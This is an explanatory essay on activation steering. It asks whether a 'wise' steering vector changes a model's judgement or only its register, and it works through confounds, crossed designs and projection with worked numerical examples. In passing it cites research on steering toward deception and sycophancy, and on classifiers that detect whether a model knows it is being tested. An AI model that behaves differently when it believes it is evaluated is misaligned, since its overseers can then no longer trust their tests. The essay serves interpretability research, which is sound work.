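# Steering language models toward wisdom: why the style changes more easily than the judgement

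## What would it mean to steer a model toward wisdom?

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it does a long series of calculations on lists of numbers. In activation steering, researchers add another list, which they have chosen, partway through those calculations. Depending on the list, the text may become more flattering, ruder or more generous.

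Researchers have steered models toward dozens of character traits. Wisdom is an obvious candidate, since people now bring language models their family quarrels and moral dilemmas. But unlike cheerfulness, which we can mostly judge by how someone sounds, wisdom also depends on making good choices. Steering might make a model's answers more reflective while leaving its choices unchanged or making them worse, and a reader who attended only to the tone would not notice. So the question is whether steering a model toward wisdom improves its decisions or only changes how it talks about them.

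### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, each of which performs the same kind of operation with its own learned numbers, called weights. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model often used in steering research, has 28 layers. At every layer, the model represents each token of the text as a list of several thousand numbers, called the token's activation at that layer. Activations in early layers mostly reflect which word the token is, while those in later layers also carry information about the sentence, the topic and what is likely to come next.

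Each layer computes something from the list of numbers it receives and adds the result to that list. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as the activation at each layer's output, which is the sum of what the layer received and what it computed. Steering is possible because a researcher can also add something to this running total, and the layers above will process the altered total as they would any other.

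A list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with very many dimensions, and the difference between two points is a direction. Experiments have repeatedly found that broad features of a text, including the character it seems to come from, correspond roughly to directions in this space. This would explain why adding one particular list produces rudeness.

### The recipe

Researchers find the direction for a trait by comparing a model's activations on texts that differ in that trait. *Activation Addition*, a 2023 paper by Turner and colleagues, computed a steering vector from the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts. Earlier work had learned such vectors by optimisation. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues extended the idea to large sets of contrastive pairs, which are matched texts that show a trait and its absence. Averaging over many pairs removes much of what is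 peculiar to any one of them.

Write h⁺ for the activations that the model produces on texts with the trait and h⁻ for those on texts without it, all at the same layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

While the model writes, the researcher replaces the activation h at that layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α, the steering coefficient, sets how strongly the vector acts. A toy case with three numbers in place of several thousand shows the arithmetic. If the trait texts average (3, 1, 0) and the others average (1, 1, 2), then v is (2, 0, −2). With α at 0.5, an activation of (4, 2, 5) becomes (5, 2, 4). The middle number stays put because the two sets of texts did not differ there.

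Subtraction removes what the two sets share, such as grammar and subject matter, and keeps the average differences between them, including unintended ones. For example, if the texts with the trait are also longer, v will partly represent length.

Steering also adds the same vector v whether the question is about a divorce or a tax return, and whether the next word will be "perhaps" or "no". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the intervention as one addition at one layer, repeated at every step of generation.

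### A vector for "wise"

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the task of supplying the contrasting texts. *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary of their work by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a pipeline that takes a trait's name and a plain-language description and returns a steering vector for that trait, called a persona vector. In principle, the pipeline accepts any trait that one can define. Several groups have since rebuilt it with small variations, so it is easy to say what would happen if one gave it the word "wise".

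Steering a model toward wisdom begins with a description of the trait. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes altruism in a single sentence about responses that emphasise benefiting others, often to the speaker's disadvantage. A similar sentence for wisdom might describe responses that consider several perspectives, acknowledge the limits of what the speaker knows, and fit the advice to the situation.

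A strong language model then uses the description to write instructions, questions and a scoring prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), which applied the procedure to 240 traits, reproduces the prompt for this step. It specifies five pairs of opposed instructions and forty questions. For "wise", one instruction might tell the model to answer as a thoughtful adviser who sees more than one side, and the opposing instruction might tell it to answer rashly and from a single point of view. The questions must let the trait show without naming it, as in "My brother wants to borrow money again; what should I do?"

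Next, the model to be steered answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked each of 20 questions with five phrasings of the instruction, which gives 100 answers per trait, and held back another 20 questions for testing. Sun and Zhang used 50 moral dilemmas with five instructions of each kind.

Models do not always follow instructions, so a second model, the judge, rates each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the answer meant to show the trait scored at least 50 and its partner scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) reports a filter that requires at least 50 for the trait and at least 50 for coherence. The researchers record the activations on each remaining answer, average them over its tokens, average the results within each group of answers, and subtract one group's average from the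 other's.

This produces one vector per layer, and the researchers have to pick one. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a common way to choose. Researchers steer at each candidate layer with the coefficient fixed at 2, and the judge rates the results. They keep the layer with the highest trait rating among those where coherence is at least 50. Others take a layer about halfway through the model or a little later. Sun and Zhang chose layer 20 of 28.

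The coefficient is also chosen by trial and error. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, raised it from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers values from 1 to 20 and reports that expression of the trait peaks at moderate strength and then falls, while coherence and relevance decline throughout. At large coefficients, Sun and Zhang's model became grandiose, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and gave reasons that did not match its final choice. Coefficients do not carry over from one paper to another, because vectors and activations differ in size. Moskvoretskii and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the vector to the typical size of the activations at its layer, so their coefficient is a fraction of that size.

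Finally, the researchers have the model answer the held-back questions with and without the vector and compare the judge's ratings, called trait scores. A clear rise in the score with the vector counts as success.

Every check in this procedure relies on the judge, and the scoring prompt that Lu and colleagues reproduce instructs it to "focus only on whether the model exhibits this trait". That is adequate for rudeness, since a reply that reads as rude is rude, but not for wisdom, because no one compares the answers with correct ones. The judge helps to select the texts that define the vector, helps to choose the layer and the coefficient, and then evaluates the result. A vector's name can also be misleading. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics and another for utilitarianism, and found that either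 vector moved the scores for both theories alike.

### What wisdom involves

Psychologists have several rival accounts of wisdom. The most useful one here comes from a group of psychologists and computer scientists writing about machines. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues define wisdom as "a suite of abilities used to solve intractable problems". They call a problem intractable if calculation cannot settle it. This may be because the values at stake have no common scale, nobody can put probabilities on the outcomes, the situation lies far outside past experience, or working out the best option would take more computation than anyone has.

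The abilities come in two layers. Object-level strategies deal with the problem itself. Many are rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case"; others involve telling oneself a causal story or using a formal tool such as a medical risk score. There are too many of these strategies, and they conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both sound advice. Metacognitive strategies are therefore needed to manage the object-level ones by finding the information a strategy needs, settling which to follow when several conflict, and checking whether the result makes sense.

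Johnson and colleagues list six of these. Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know. Context adaptability is spotting the features that make a situation like or unlike others. Perspective seeking is drawing on several points of view, and viewpoint balancing is reconciling conflicting interests. Scenario flexibility is imagining the different ways things could go, and epistemic deference is yielding to someone who knows better.

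Their best example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague about a patient. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, which is humility, and asks the colleague, who knows the patient's history, for another perspective. She then considers whether this patient's circumstances limit how far the colleague's expertise applies, and adopts the colleague's view. Every step could have gone wrong, and the same modest behaviour would have been a mistake if the junior doctor had known less than she did.

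If wisdom, as defined here, is for problems that calculation cannot settle, then questions with known answers may be the wrong way to test for it. Johnson and colleagues write that the metacognition they have in mind aims less at one correct answer than at seeing a situation as clearly as possible. A perfect score on textbook problems would therefore not show that a model is wise. But the component abilities have effects that we can check. For example, we can find out whether someone in the room knows more about the patient, or whether a forecast made under deep uncertainty came true. If a steered model is no better at telling when to doubt itself in cases where the facts are available, it would be strange to credit it with that ability in cases where they are not.

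### Tendencies and competence-dependent traits

A tendency is a trait you have simply by behaving a certain way often enough. Rudeness and cheerfulness are tendencies, and altruism is close to one because giving more takes no skill. When Sun and Zhang steered a model toward altruism in a game where it could give away part of $100, its average gift rose from $15 to as much as $55.

Other traits are competence-dependent, meaning that a person has them only if they also do something well. Someone who constantly makes jokes that fail has a tendency to joke but isn't witty. Intellectual humility, which is closer to wisdom, also depends on competence. A forecaster who adds "but I could be wrong" to every prediction has a habit of hedging. To be humble in the full sense, the forecaster must be unsure about the predictions that tend to fail and confident about those that tend to hold, and it takes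 knowledge to tell them apart.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found a hint that the distinction also matters inside models. They extracted vectors for four traits at many points during the initial training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The effect of the "evil" vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens of training text, very early in the run. The effect of the "humorous" vector had barely emerged by the end. They attribute this to humour requiring a feel for language in use, which the model was still acquiring. This is one comparison of a few traits, and part of the gap may exist because crude malice is very common online.

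Most of what people call wisdom combines a tendency with a competence. In the preprint of their article, Johnson and colleagues define epistemic deference as willingness to defer to others' expertise "when appropriate". The willingness is a tendency, but judging when deference is appropriate takes competence. A model might already be able to make that judgement and yet seldom defer, because its training rewarded confident answers. Pushing it toward deferring might then bring out a latent capability, one that its weights support but that it does not use by default. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to giving a model an ability it did not have. Whether a "wise" vector could elicit better judgement depends on what the model can already do, which a trait score does not measure.

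### The same dilemma, answered twice

An invented case shows how an answer can have a wise manner without wise judgement, or the reverse. A woman has spent £9,000 restoring an old van she means to sell. A mechanic she trusts says it needs another £4,000 of work and will then fetch £6,000. A buyer offers her £3,500 today for the van as it stands. She wants to end up with as much money as possible, and asks what to do.

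A plain reply would be "Take the £3,500. If you finish the van, you will have £2,000 left after paying for the work, and the £9,000 is gone either way."

A reflective reply might read, "There is rarely a single right answer to a question like this, and I can see only part of the picture. A quick sale would bring relief, and relief has its value. But it may help to ask how you will look back on this in five years, and what the months of work have meant to you. A buyer in a hurry does not always see what a thing is worth. I hold this lightly, but on balance I would lean toward finishing what you began."

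The plain reply is right and the reflective reply would cost her £1,500. Yet the reflective reply has a phrase for nearly everything in the earlier description of "wise". It admits limits, looks at the matter from more than one side and speaks to her situation. A judge model that rated the two replies against that description would very probably rate the reflective reply higher. The reflective reply has the register of wisdom, meaning the tone, vocabulary, hedging, length and layout, but its phrases don't contribute to the reasoning as they would in a wise person's. Its admission of ignorance doesn't concern anything uncertain, and its long view brings money she cannot recover back into the decision. Johnson and colleagues warn of the same danger when they discuss training in the preprint, writing that an output "may please a human judge for the wrong reasons".

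Reflection is compatible with good judgement. A better reply than either might give the plain answer and then ask whether the mechanic's estimate is firm, since the calculation would change if the finished van could sell for £8,000. The example shows only that a trait score and the quality of a choice can change independently. Testing whether they do so under steering requires ground-truth decision tasks, in which the model must commit to a choice or a probability that can be scored against a known answer or outcome.

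### How much direct evidence exists

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to build a steering vector for wisdom and test it on decisions with known right answers. New steering papers come out every month, so an obscure one may exist, but the well-known trait lists do not include wisdom. Chen and colleagues concentrated on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. Zeng and colleagues assembled 53 traits from four domains, and "wise" is not among them. The nearest is "epistemic humility", which both models they studied already expressed strongly without steering. The evidence therefore has to come from related experiments, in a field that has grown more cautious. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes early optimism that faded once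 it became clear how unevenly steering works.

The closest approach to a direct test concerns advice. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, studied whether models comfort, challenge or give practical help as a situation requires. The hopeful view had something going for it in their model, the small open OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. A simple classifier that read the model's activations before it began to answer could pick the fitting approach with 65% accuracy, while the replies themselves took that approach only 31% of the time. (A classifier that saw little more than the words of the question reached 60%, so much of the signal was lying on the surface, and nothing shows that the model makes use of it.)

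Kumar and colleagues then tried to close the gap by steering. Pushing the model away from sycophancy barely helped. Among posts that called for a challenge, the share that received a constructive one rose from 16% to 20%. A vector built specifically from examples of constructive challenge raised the share to 39%, but challenges where none was called for also rose, from 1% to 5%. They also steered a version of the model that had become cynical while learning to imitate human advice. Steering it from cynicism toward constructive challenge did not make constructive challenges more common, and the judged quality of its advice fell. They conclude that steering changes the mix of approaches without reliably improving the advice. These experiments still fall short of a test of judgement, because the standard for a fitting approach came from popular replies on Reddit, other language models rated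 the steered replies, and the questions, which were about people's lives, had no answer key.

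## What does a set of "wise" and "unwise" texts teach a steering vector?

When Kumar and colleagues steered a model with a vector made from examples of constructive challenge, it also began to challenge people when nothing called for it. The examples all showed how a challenge sounds, but they may have contained much less information about when to make one. A "wise" vector would have the same problem. A model that writes "wise" and "unwise" texts from a description will probably make them differ more reliably in style than in judgement, and subtracting the activations for one set from those for the other keeps both differences.

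### Why register dominates the average

A feature contributes more to a difference of means when the difference is larger and more consistently favours the same set. Large differences cancel out if they favour each set equally often, so a small but consistent difference can contribute more. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which covers vectors that steer a model from one word to another, says that two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax, answer format and task framing, among other things. It adds that the resulting direction "may encode artifacts rather than the intended concept".

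Suppose a model must answer forty questions as a thoughtful adviser and then again as a rash one. It can sound thoughtful in every answer by hedging, mentioning a second point of view and using more words, but choosing better is harder. It may well choose correctly under both instructions on an easy question, and it may choose wrongly under both on a difficult one. So nearly every pair of answers differs in style, but only some pairs differ in the quality of the choice, and in those the cautious option is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

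Filtering the answers can widen the stylistic gap between the wise and unwise texts. Lu and colleagues generated 2,400 answers for each side of each trait, and kept a trait only if enough pairs of instructions produced answers at least 50 points apart on the judge's scale. That removes traits the model failed to act out, but it also favours differences that are obvious to the judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge against human ratings, but concede that it may still systematically favour some ways of expressing a trait. If a judge scores hedged advice as wiser, filtering will discard good advice that is blunt, and the remaining wise and unwise texts will differ even more consistently in register.

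Existing steering vectors already mix manner with competence. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.751 between the vectors for "calm" and "dependable", on a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are at right angles and −1 that they point in opposite directions. The vectors overlap this much even though a calm person can be unreliable. The paper attributes the overlap to cultural stereotypes in the model's training text. The contrasting texts used to make the vectors may also contribute, since a model playing a dependable person will tend to write calmly.

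### A worked example

Suppose that two numbers describe everything of interest in a text, one for its register and one for whether its choice is correct. For each of 100 questions with two options, a model writes a "wise" text in favor of one option and an "unwise" text in favor of the other.

The wise text is more reflective by 4 units every time. In 60 pairs it also makes the right choice, a difference of +3. In the other 40 the unwise text is right, a difference of −3. The average difference in choice is

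(60 × 3 − 40 × 3) / 100 = 0.6

and the steering vector is (4, 0.6). Its squared length is 4² + 0.6² = 16.36, of which register supplies 16, or about 98%.

Within any single pair, the difference in choice is three quarters as large as the difference in register. But the difference in choice changes sign from pair to pair, so it nearly cancels out in the average. A person who followed the wise texts would be right 60% of the time, compared with 40% for someone who followed the unwise texts. That advantage accounts for 2% of the vector's squared length.

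Collecting more pairs would not help, because the average would only settle more firmly on the same mixture, (4, 0.6). Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) saw vectors settle in this way in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Their vectors varied widely between samples of 5 to 30 training examples, but were almost identical between samples of 200 to 500, with cosines above 0.99.

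A larger coefficient would not help either. At a coefficient of 1, the vector moves the model 0.6 units toward the correct choice. Moving it the full 3 units would require a coefficient of 5, which would also move the register by 20 units, five times the gap between a wise text and an unwise one. Coherence falls as the coefficient rises, so the prose would probably become incoherent before the model moved the full 3 units.

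The numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the true proportions for wisdom. But researchers have measured how much of a vector an unintended difference can account for.

### Evidence from steering experiments

In the clearest case, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (October 2026) deliberately added a confound to the training data in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the example texts into five groups by topic. One version of the training data kept the natural mix of topics, while the other, of the same size, took about 90% of its examples from a single group.

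They computed each vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for the target concept, which is similar to the usual method. Steering scored 0.565 with the natural mix and 0.306 with the skewed data, on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. The cosine between the skewed vector and the topic direction was 0.849, so about 72% of the vector's squared length lay along the topic direction. The researchers had to add this confound deliberately, whereas a description of wisdom would introduce register as a confound on its own.

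An older experiment shows that balancing the examples may not be enough. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, steered two chat models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions. They randomised the answer letters so that "A" stood for the target behaviour as often as "B" did, which should have cancelled out the effect of the letters in the average. Steering still worked better toward one letter than the other, and the favoured letter varied between sets. In several sets, steering shifted the model away from the target behaviour on almost half of the questions.

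Balancing the texts for a feature can keep that feature out of the vector, but the vector's effect may still depend on it. For example, a "wise" vector from perfectly balanced texts might work better on a model that is already writing reflectively than on one that is writing plainly. Tan and colleagues found the letter effect even though they had balanced their data.

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause of such failures in the training pairs. They tested Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, and steering again pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across sets. Each pair of answers gives its own difference vector. Steering had larger effects and backfired less often when these vectors pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis on the same work,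 concludes that one straight direction is too simple to approximate many behaviours.

This makes low agreement among pairs a useful warning sign, but checking for it would not reveal the problem in the worked example. The pair differences there are (4, 3) and (4, −3), and their cosines with the average vector (4, 0.6) are 0.88 and 0.70. The set would look coherent, and steering with its vector would probably have a reliable effect, but on register rather than judgement.

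### Crossing register with correctness

A better design varies register and correctness separately. For example, the woman with the half-restored van should sell it today for £3,500. A reply can tell her to sell or to keep going, and it can do either in one plain sentence or in a reflective paragraph. The set would contain equal numbers of all four kinds of reply across many questions, with each kind labelled by its position on the two scales, register first.

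| | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective | (4, 3) | (4, 0) |
| Plain | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |

The right replies average (2, 3) and the wrong ones average (2, 0). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 3), which contains no register because both averages have the same amount of it. The same texts also give a register vector, (4, 0), when the plain row's average is subtracted from the reflective row's.

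The cells have to contain equal numbers of replies. If 70% of the right replies were reflective and only 30% of the wrong ones, 1.6 units of register would remain in the vector. The reflective style also has to be the same in right and wrong replies. If the model generating the replies makes the wrong ones slightly more florid, the vector will include that extra floridness with a minus sign.

Other fields already use this design. *Qistas* (2026) is a protocol for testing the fairness of language models in Iraq. Its question authors write 40% to 50% of the templates twice with the same meaning, once in Modern Standard Arabic and once in Iraqi Arabic. An evaluator can then separate the effect of the social group in the question from the effect of the register.

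*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how much crossing can change a result. Earlier studies had trained simple classifiers on a model's activations to detect whether the model was facing a test or an ordinary user. But test questions usually have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, that ordinary requests lack. When Devbunova trained a classifier on the usual material, it labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests if they were written in the form of test questions. After training on all four combinations of purpose and format, the error fell to 7.2%.

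The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the new classifier was tested on examples from the same four collections it was trained on and could partly have learned to recognise the collections. The experiment also involved only reading activations, not steering. The confound was layout, and putting ordinary requests into a formal academic tone had almost no effect on the original classifier. Tone therefore isn't always the confound, which is a reason to vary each possible confound separately.

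### Is there a direction for "correct choice"?

The crossed design removes register, but it can find a direction for correct choice only if the model has one. The worked example had one by assumption, because correctness was given its own number. In a real model, good choices about vans, loans and chest pains might not share a direction.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) offers a partial test using true and false statements. Vicidomini took pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet" and looked for the main direction in which a small model's activations differed between them. The score is the chance that a random true statement lies further along this direction than a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On common facts that the model knew, the direction scored 0.938. A classifier that could use the whole activation scored 0.989, so one direction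 held most of the signal.

It scored lower on harder material. The score was 0.792 on a collection with many obscure facts, of which the model could produce only about a third, and 0.638 on a mixture of two quite different collections. The full classifier still scored 0.841 on the mixture, so the information about truth was still there, but much less of it lay along one shared direction. Sound decisions in different areas of life surely vary more than these statements did.

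Vicidomini also found that negation was a confound, much like register. A direction derived from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it ranked the negated ones almost perfectly backwards. Averaging the directions for affirmative and negated statements, as a crossed design does, raised the score on negated statements to 0.954. Without that averaging, the strongest direction in the mixed pairs aligned closely with negation (a cosine of 0.959) and only weakly with truth in general (0.157).

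These results make it plausible that crossing could recover something like "this answer is right" for simple questions the model can already answer. But they concern how models process statements they are given, and moving a model along the direction might not lead to correct choices. If no common direction exists, the differences between right and wrong texts will mostly cancel out, and their average will be barely longer than one computed with randomly shuffled labels. The researcher would then at least see that the method had failed, whereas a vector that mostly captured register would hide the failure.

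### Different vectors with the same trait score

Even clean texts may not determine a single vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that the effects of steering on a model's output can never pick out one direction as the true one. Let J be the table of numbers that records how much each of the model's output scores changes when one slightly changes each number in the activation. For small changes, steering with v shifts the output scores by αJv. Suppose some other direction v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

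J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and steering with v + v₀ gives the same output as steering with v. Since one can add any multiple of v₀, infinitely many vectors do the same job.

The argument treats the model as linear, which is accurate only for small changes, and assumes that some directions have no effect at all. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of such directions from how activations vary, without computing J. They then extracted two vectors for each of five traits, including politeness and truthfulness, in two models. One vector was the usual difference of means, and the other was the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, so the vectors were seldom close, but the trait scores they produced differed little.

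Their own measurements suggest, however, that the outputs differed. In the Qwen model, steering with the truthfulness vector moved the scores for the next token by 113. Adding a random vector of equal length, at right angles to the first, moved them by a further 118, but the trait scores hardly changed.

That is the more worrying result for wisdom. In the worked example, the vectors (4, 0.6) and (4, −0.6) would make the model sound equally wise and get about the same trait score, but the second would push it toward wrong choices. Braun and colleagues also wrote their training prompts for the same trait in seven ways. The resulting vectors performed about equally well but differed in direction, with pairwise cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86.

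A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a short list of features that people can often interpret. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, found that it gives misleading results when applied directly to a steering vector. When they decomposed a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), the strongest feature had a value of 95, but even a list of zeros gave the same feature a value of 89. Sparse autoencoders are designed for whole activations, and the subtraction that produces a steering vector removes the parts that all activations share. They also cannot represent negative amounts, which are needed for features that are stronger in the texts without the trait. About half of the features involved were of this kind. Mayne and colleagues suggest decomposing the two sets of activations first and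 subtracting afterwards.

A cruder check is to compute the cosine between the "wise" vector and a known register vector, as Xenos and colleagues did with topic. They also listed the words that ranked highest for each vector. For a concept about dates in computer programs, the top words for the ordinary difference-of-means vector included "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". If the top words for a "wise" vector were ones like "perhaps" and "nuanced", that would suggest the vector had captured register.

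### Building better pairs

The worked example can also show what several remedies would achieve.

| How one builds the vector | Register | Correct choice | Register's share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wise" minus "unwise" | 4 | 0.6 | 98% |
| The same, with matched tone or with register projected out | 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Plain right answers minus eloquent wrong ones | −4 | 3 | 64% |
| Right minus wrong, in the original 100 pairs | 0.8 | 3 | 7% |
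| Right minus wrong, in four equal cells | 0 | 3 | 0% |

**Matching length and tone.** The most closely matched pairs differ in only one word. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different people or things in place of the chef. Advice needs longer texts, but one can also rewrite those to change only one property. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in AI peer reviewers, varies how confident a text sounds and then checks that the content stayed the same.

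Length needs a separate check because a difference in length can look like a difference in register. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared sentences that only models had picked out of documents with sentences that only human readers had picked. With better controls, register did not explain the difference between the two groups. The models had seemed to prefer an encyclopedic style, but their sentences were also about 20 characters longer on average, and longer sentences have more room for almost any stylistic feature.

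The token at which the activations are read also matters. Vicidomini ended every sentence with a full stop and read the activations there, so that both members of a pair ended in the same token. Without the full stop, the difference between their activations mixed truth with the identity of the final word.

Matched pairs keep register out of the vector, but only 0.6 units of correct choice remain, because the labels "wise" and "unwise" still come from a description. A component that small is easy to lose among thousands of other dimensions. Strict matching also requires both texts in a pair to sound equally sure, so no pair can show one adviser being rightly less certain than the other, even though some hedges are part of good judgement.

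**Projecting out a register vector.** Instead of rewriting texts, one can subtract the unwanted part afterwards. If u is a register vector of length 1, the corrected vector is

v′ = v − (v · u)u

where v · u measures how far v extends along u. In the example, u is (1, 0) and the result is (0, 0.6).

Part of register does seem to have a usable direction. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) treats the amount of uncertainty a model expresses as a single direction. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) supports this. When its researchers amplified 20 internal features linked to uncertainty, a small model used less certain wording. For improbable events, the shift grew as they amplified the features more, but for probable events it was small and soon stopped growing. Hedging is only one part of a wise tone, though, and a single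 vector for it would not change the other parts.

Projection can work well when the confound is clear. Xenos and colleagues removed the known topic direction from their skewed vector, and its score rose from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 that the same method reached with balanced data. Their own method, which needs no topic labels, compares the target concept with many others and keeps the directions in which the target's texts stand out and the other concepts' texts vary little. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data, and the vector's cosine with the topic direction fell to 0.071.

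That automatic method could fail for wisdom. A reflective tone distinguishes "wise" texts from texts about fishing or anger, so the method would probably keep it. The comparison set would have to include texts that are eloquent and reflective but show poor judgement.

Explicit projection needs a very accurate register vector. In the example, if the estimate had a cosine of 0.989 with the true direction, projection would leave about 0.59 units of unwanted material, about as much as the 0.6 units of correct choice it was meant to uncover. Xenos and colleagues also cite recent work showing that vectors at right angles can still affect each other's behaviour.

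**Setting plain right answers against eloquent wrong ones** breaks the link between sounding wise and being right, but it creates the opposite link. The vector is (−4, 3), and steering with it would make the model blunt. These pairs are useful as half of a crossed design, with an equal number of pairs that set reflective right answers against plain wrong ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) reports the same kind of link in image steering. Prompts that set a young woman against an old man produced an "age" vector that also changed the person's sex, and balanced prompts were part of the remedy.

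The largest gain in the table comes from labelling the texts by outcome and leaving the texts themselves unchanged. If we label the original 100 pairs by which text was right, ignoring which was meant to be wise, the right text is the reflective one in 60 pairs and the plain one in 40. Register then averages (60 × 4 − 40 × 4) / 100 = 0.8 units, while correct choice now contributes its full 3, so register's share falls from 98% to 7%. Dropping 20 of the 60 pairs in which the reflective text is right leaves 40 of each kind and reduces register's share to zero.

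Labelling texts by outcomes requires questions whose answers somebody knows or will learn. A single outcome is also partly luck, since a sensible investment can lose money. Luck averages out over many cases, but a consistent pattern in the right answers does not. If the right option is usually the cautious one, as it may be in a set of questions about scams, the vector will contain caution, and the model may then advise a woman to wait when she has a good offer for her van.

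## Which traits respond to steering, and which do not?

If steering mainly changes how a model writes, it should work well for tendencies such as cheerfulness and badly for traits that require skill, such as wit. Several groups have each steered models toward dozens of traits, and their results partly fit this prediction. But most groups measured success with judge models, which cannot easily distinguish a skill from a good imitation of it.

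### Fifty behaviours in one model

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. *What Can We Actually Steer?*, mentioned earlier, is another version of the same study. The behaviours were personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, "persona archetypes" such as pirates and vegans, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting such as capital letters.

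They built each vector in the usual way, from 200 examples at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then rated the steered answers from 0 to 100, along with answers the same model gave when a prompt alone told it to take on the behaviour.

| Category | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviours | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

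Steering toward professions also worked badly. The "doctor" vector scored 40 to 60 points lower than a prompt to act as a doctor. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but cannot supply the knowledge a particular identity requires.

Their distinction is close to the one between tendencies and competences, but the model had the relevant knowledge. It scored 89.1 on public figures when prompted for them, so it must have known a fair amount about Marie Curie. The vector failed to elicit a capability that a one-sentence prompt could. A "wise" vector might fail in the same way in a model that gives sound advice when asked for it.

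Bas and Novak give no scores for the model without steering or prompting, so readers can't tell how much of the 90.8 came from the vectors. Chat models are usually agreeable and conscientious anyway, and those are two of the five personality traits in the study. The paper is also inconsistent, because in their account of the coefficients Bas and Novak write that archetypes and format cues scored highest and that personality traits peaked lower. Both accounts put public figures last, so that result is the most reliable.

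### Stronger vectors and better-separated examples

In this study, trait scores peaked at moderate coefficients, while coherence and relevance only fell as the coefficient increased. This may be because only h carries information about the question in the formula h′ = h + αv. When the coefficient α is small, the vector adds a trait to an answer that still fits the question. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than h, and the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the user asked. The text becomes repetitive or drifts off the subject, and eventually the judge can no longer find the trait in it.

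Averaged over all trials, steered responses scored 44.0 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompted responses. Low relevance matters more for wisdom than for most traits, because wise advice has to fit the situation.

Bas and Novak tested whether vectors work better when their two sets of examples differ more sharply. Across all 50 behaviours, the correlation between this separation and the average trait score was −0.045, where 0 means no linear relationship. With so few behaviours, a true correlation of about 0.2 would still be compatible with their result. They also don't make clear whether they measured the separation in the activations or in the judge's ratings of the examples. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that a "wise" vector will work because the "wise" and "unwise" texts are easy to tell apart.

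Braun and colleagues found that vectors worked better when the pairs used to build them pointed in similar directions, which seems to conflict with Bas and Novak's result. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* defines success as a change in the gap between the model's scores for two fixed answers, while Bas and Novak had a judge rate free text. Separation might predict changes in that gap but not the judge's ratings.

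For the vegan persona, adding examples let Bas and Novak use larger coefficients before the text became incoherent, even though the average difference between the two sets shrank.

### Traits that assistants already express

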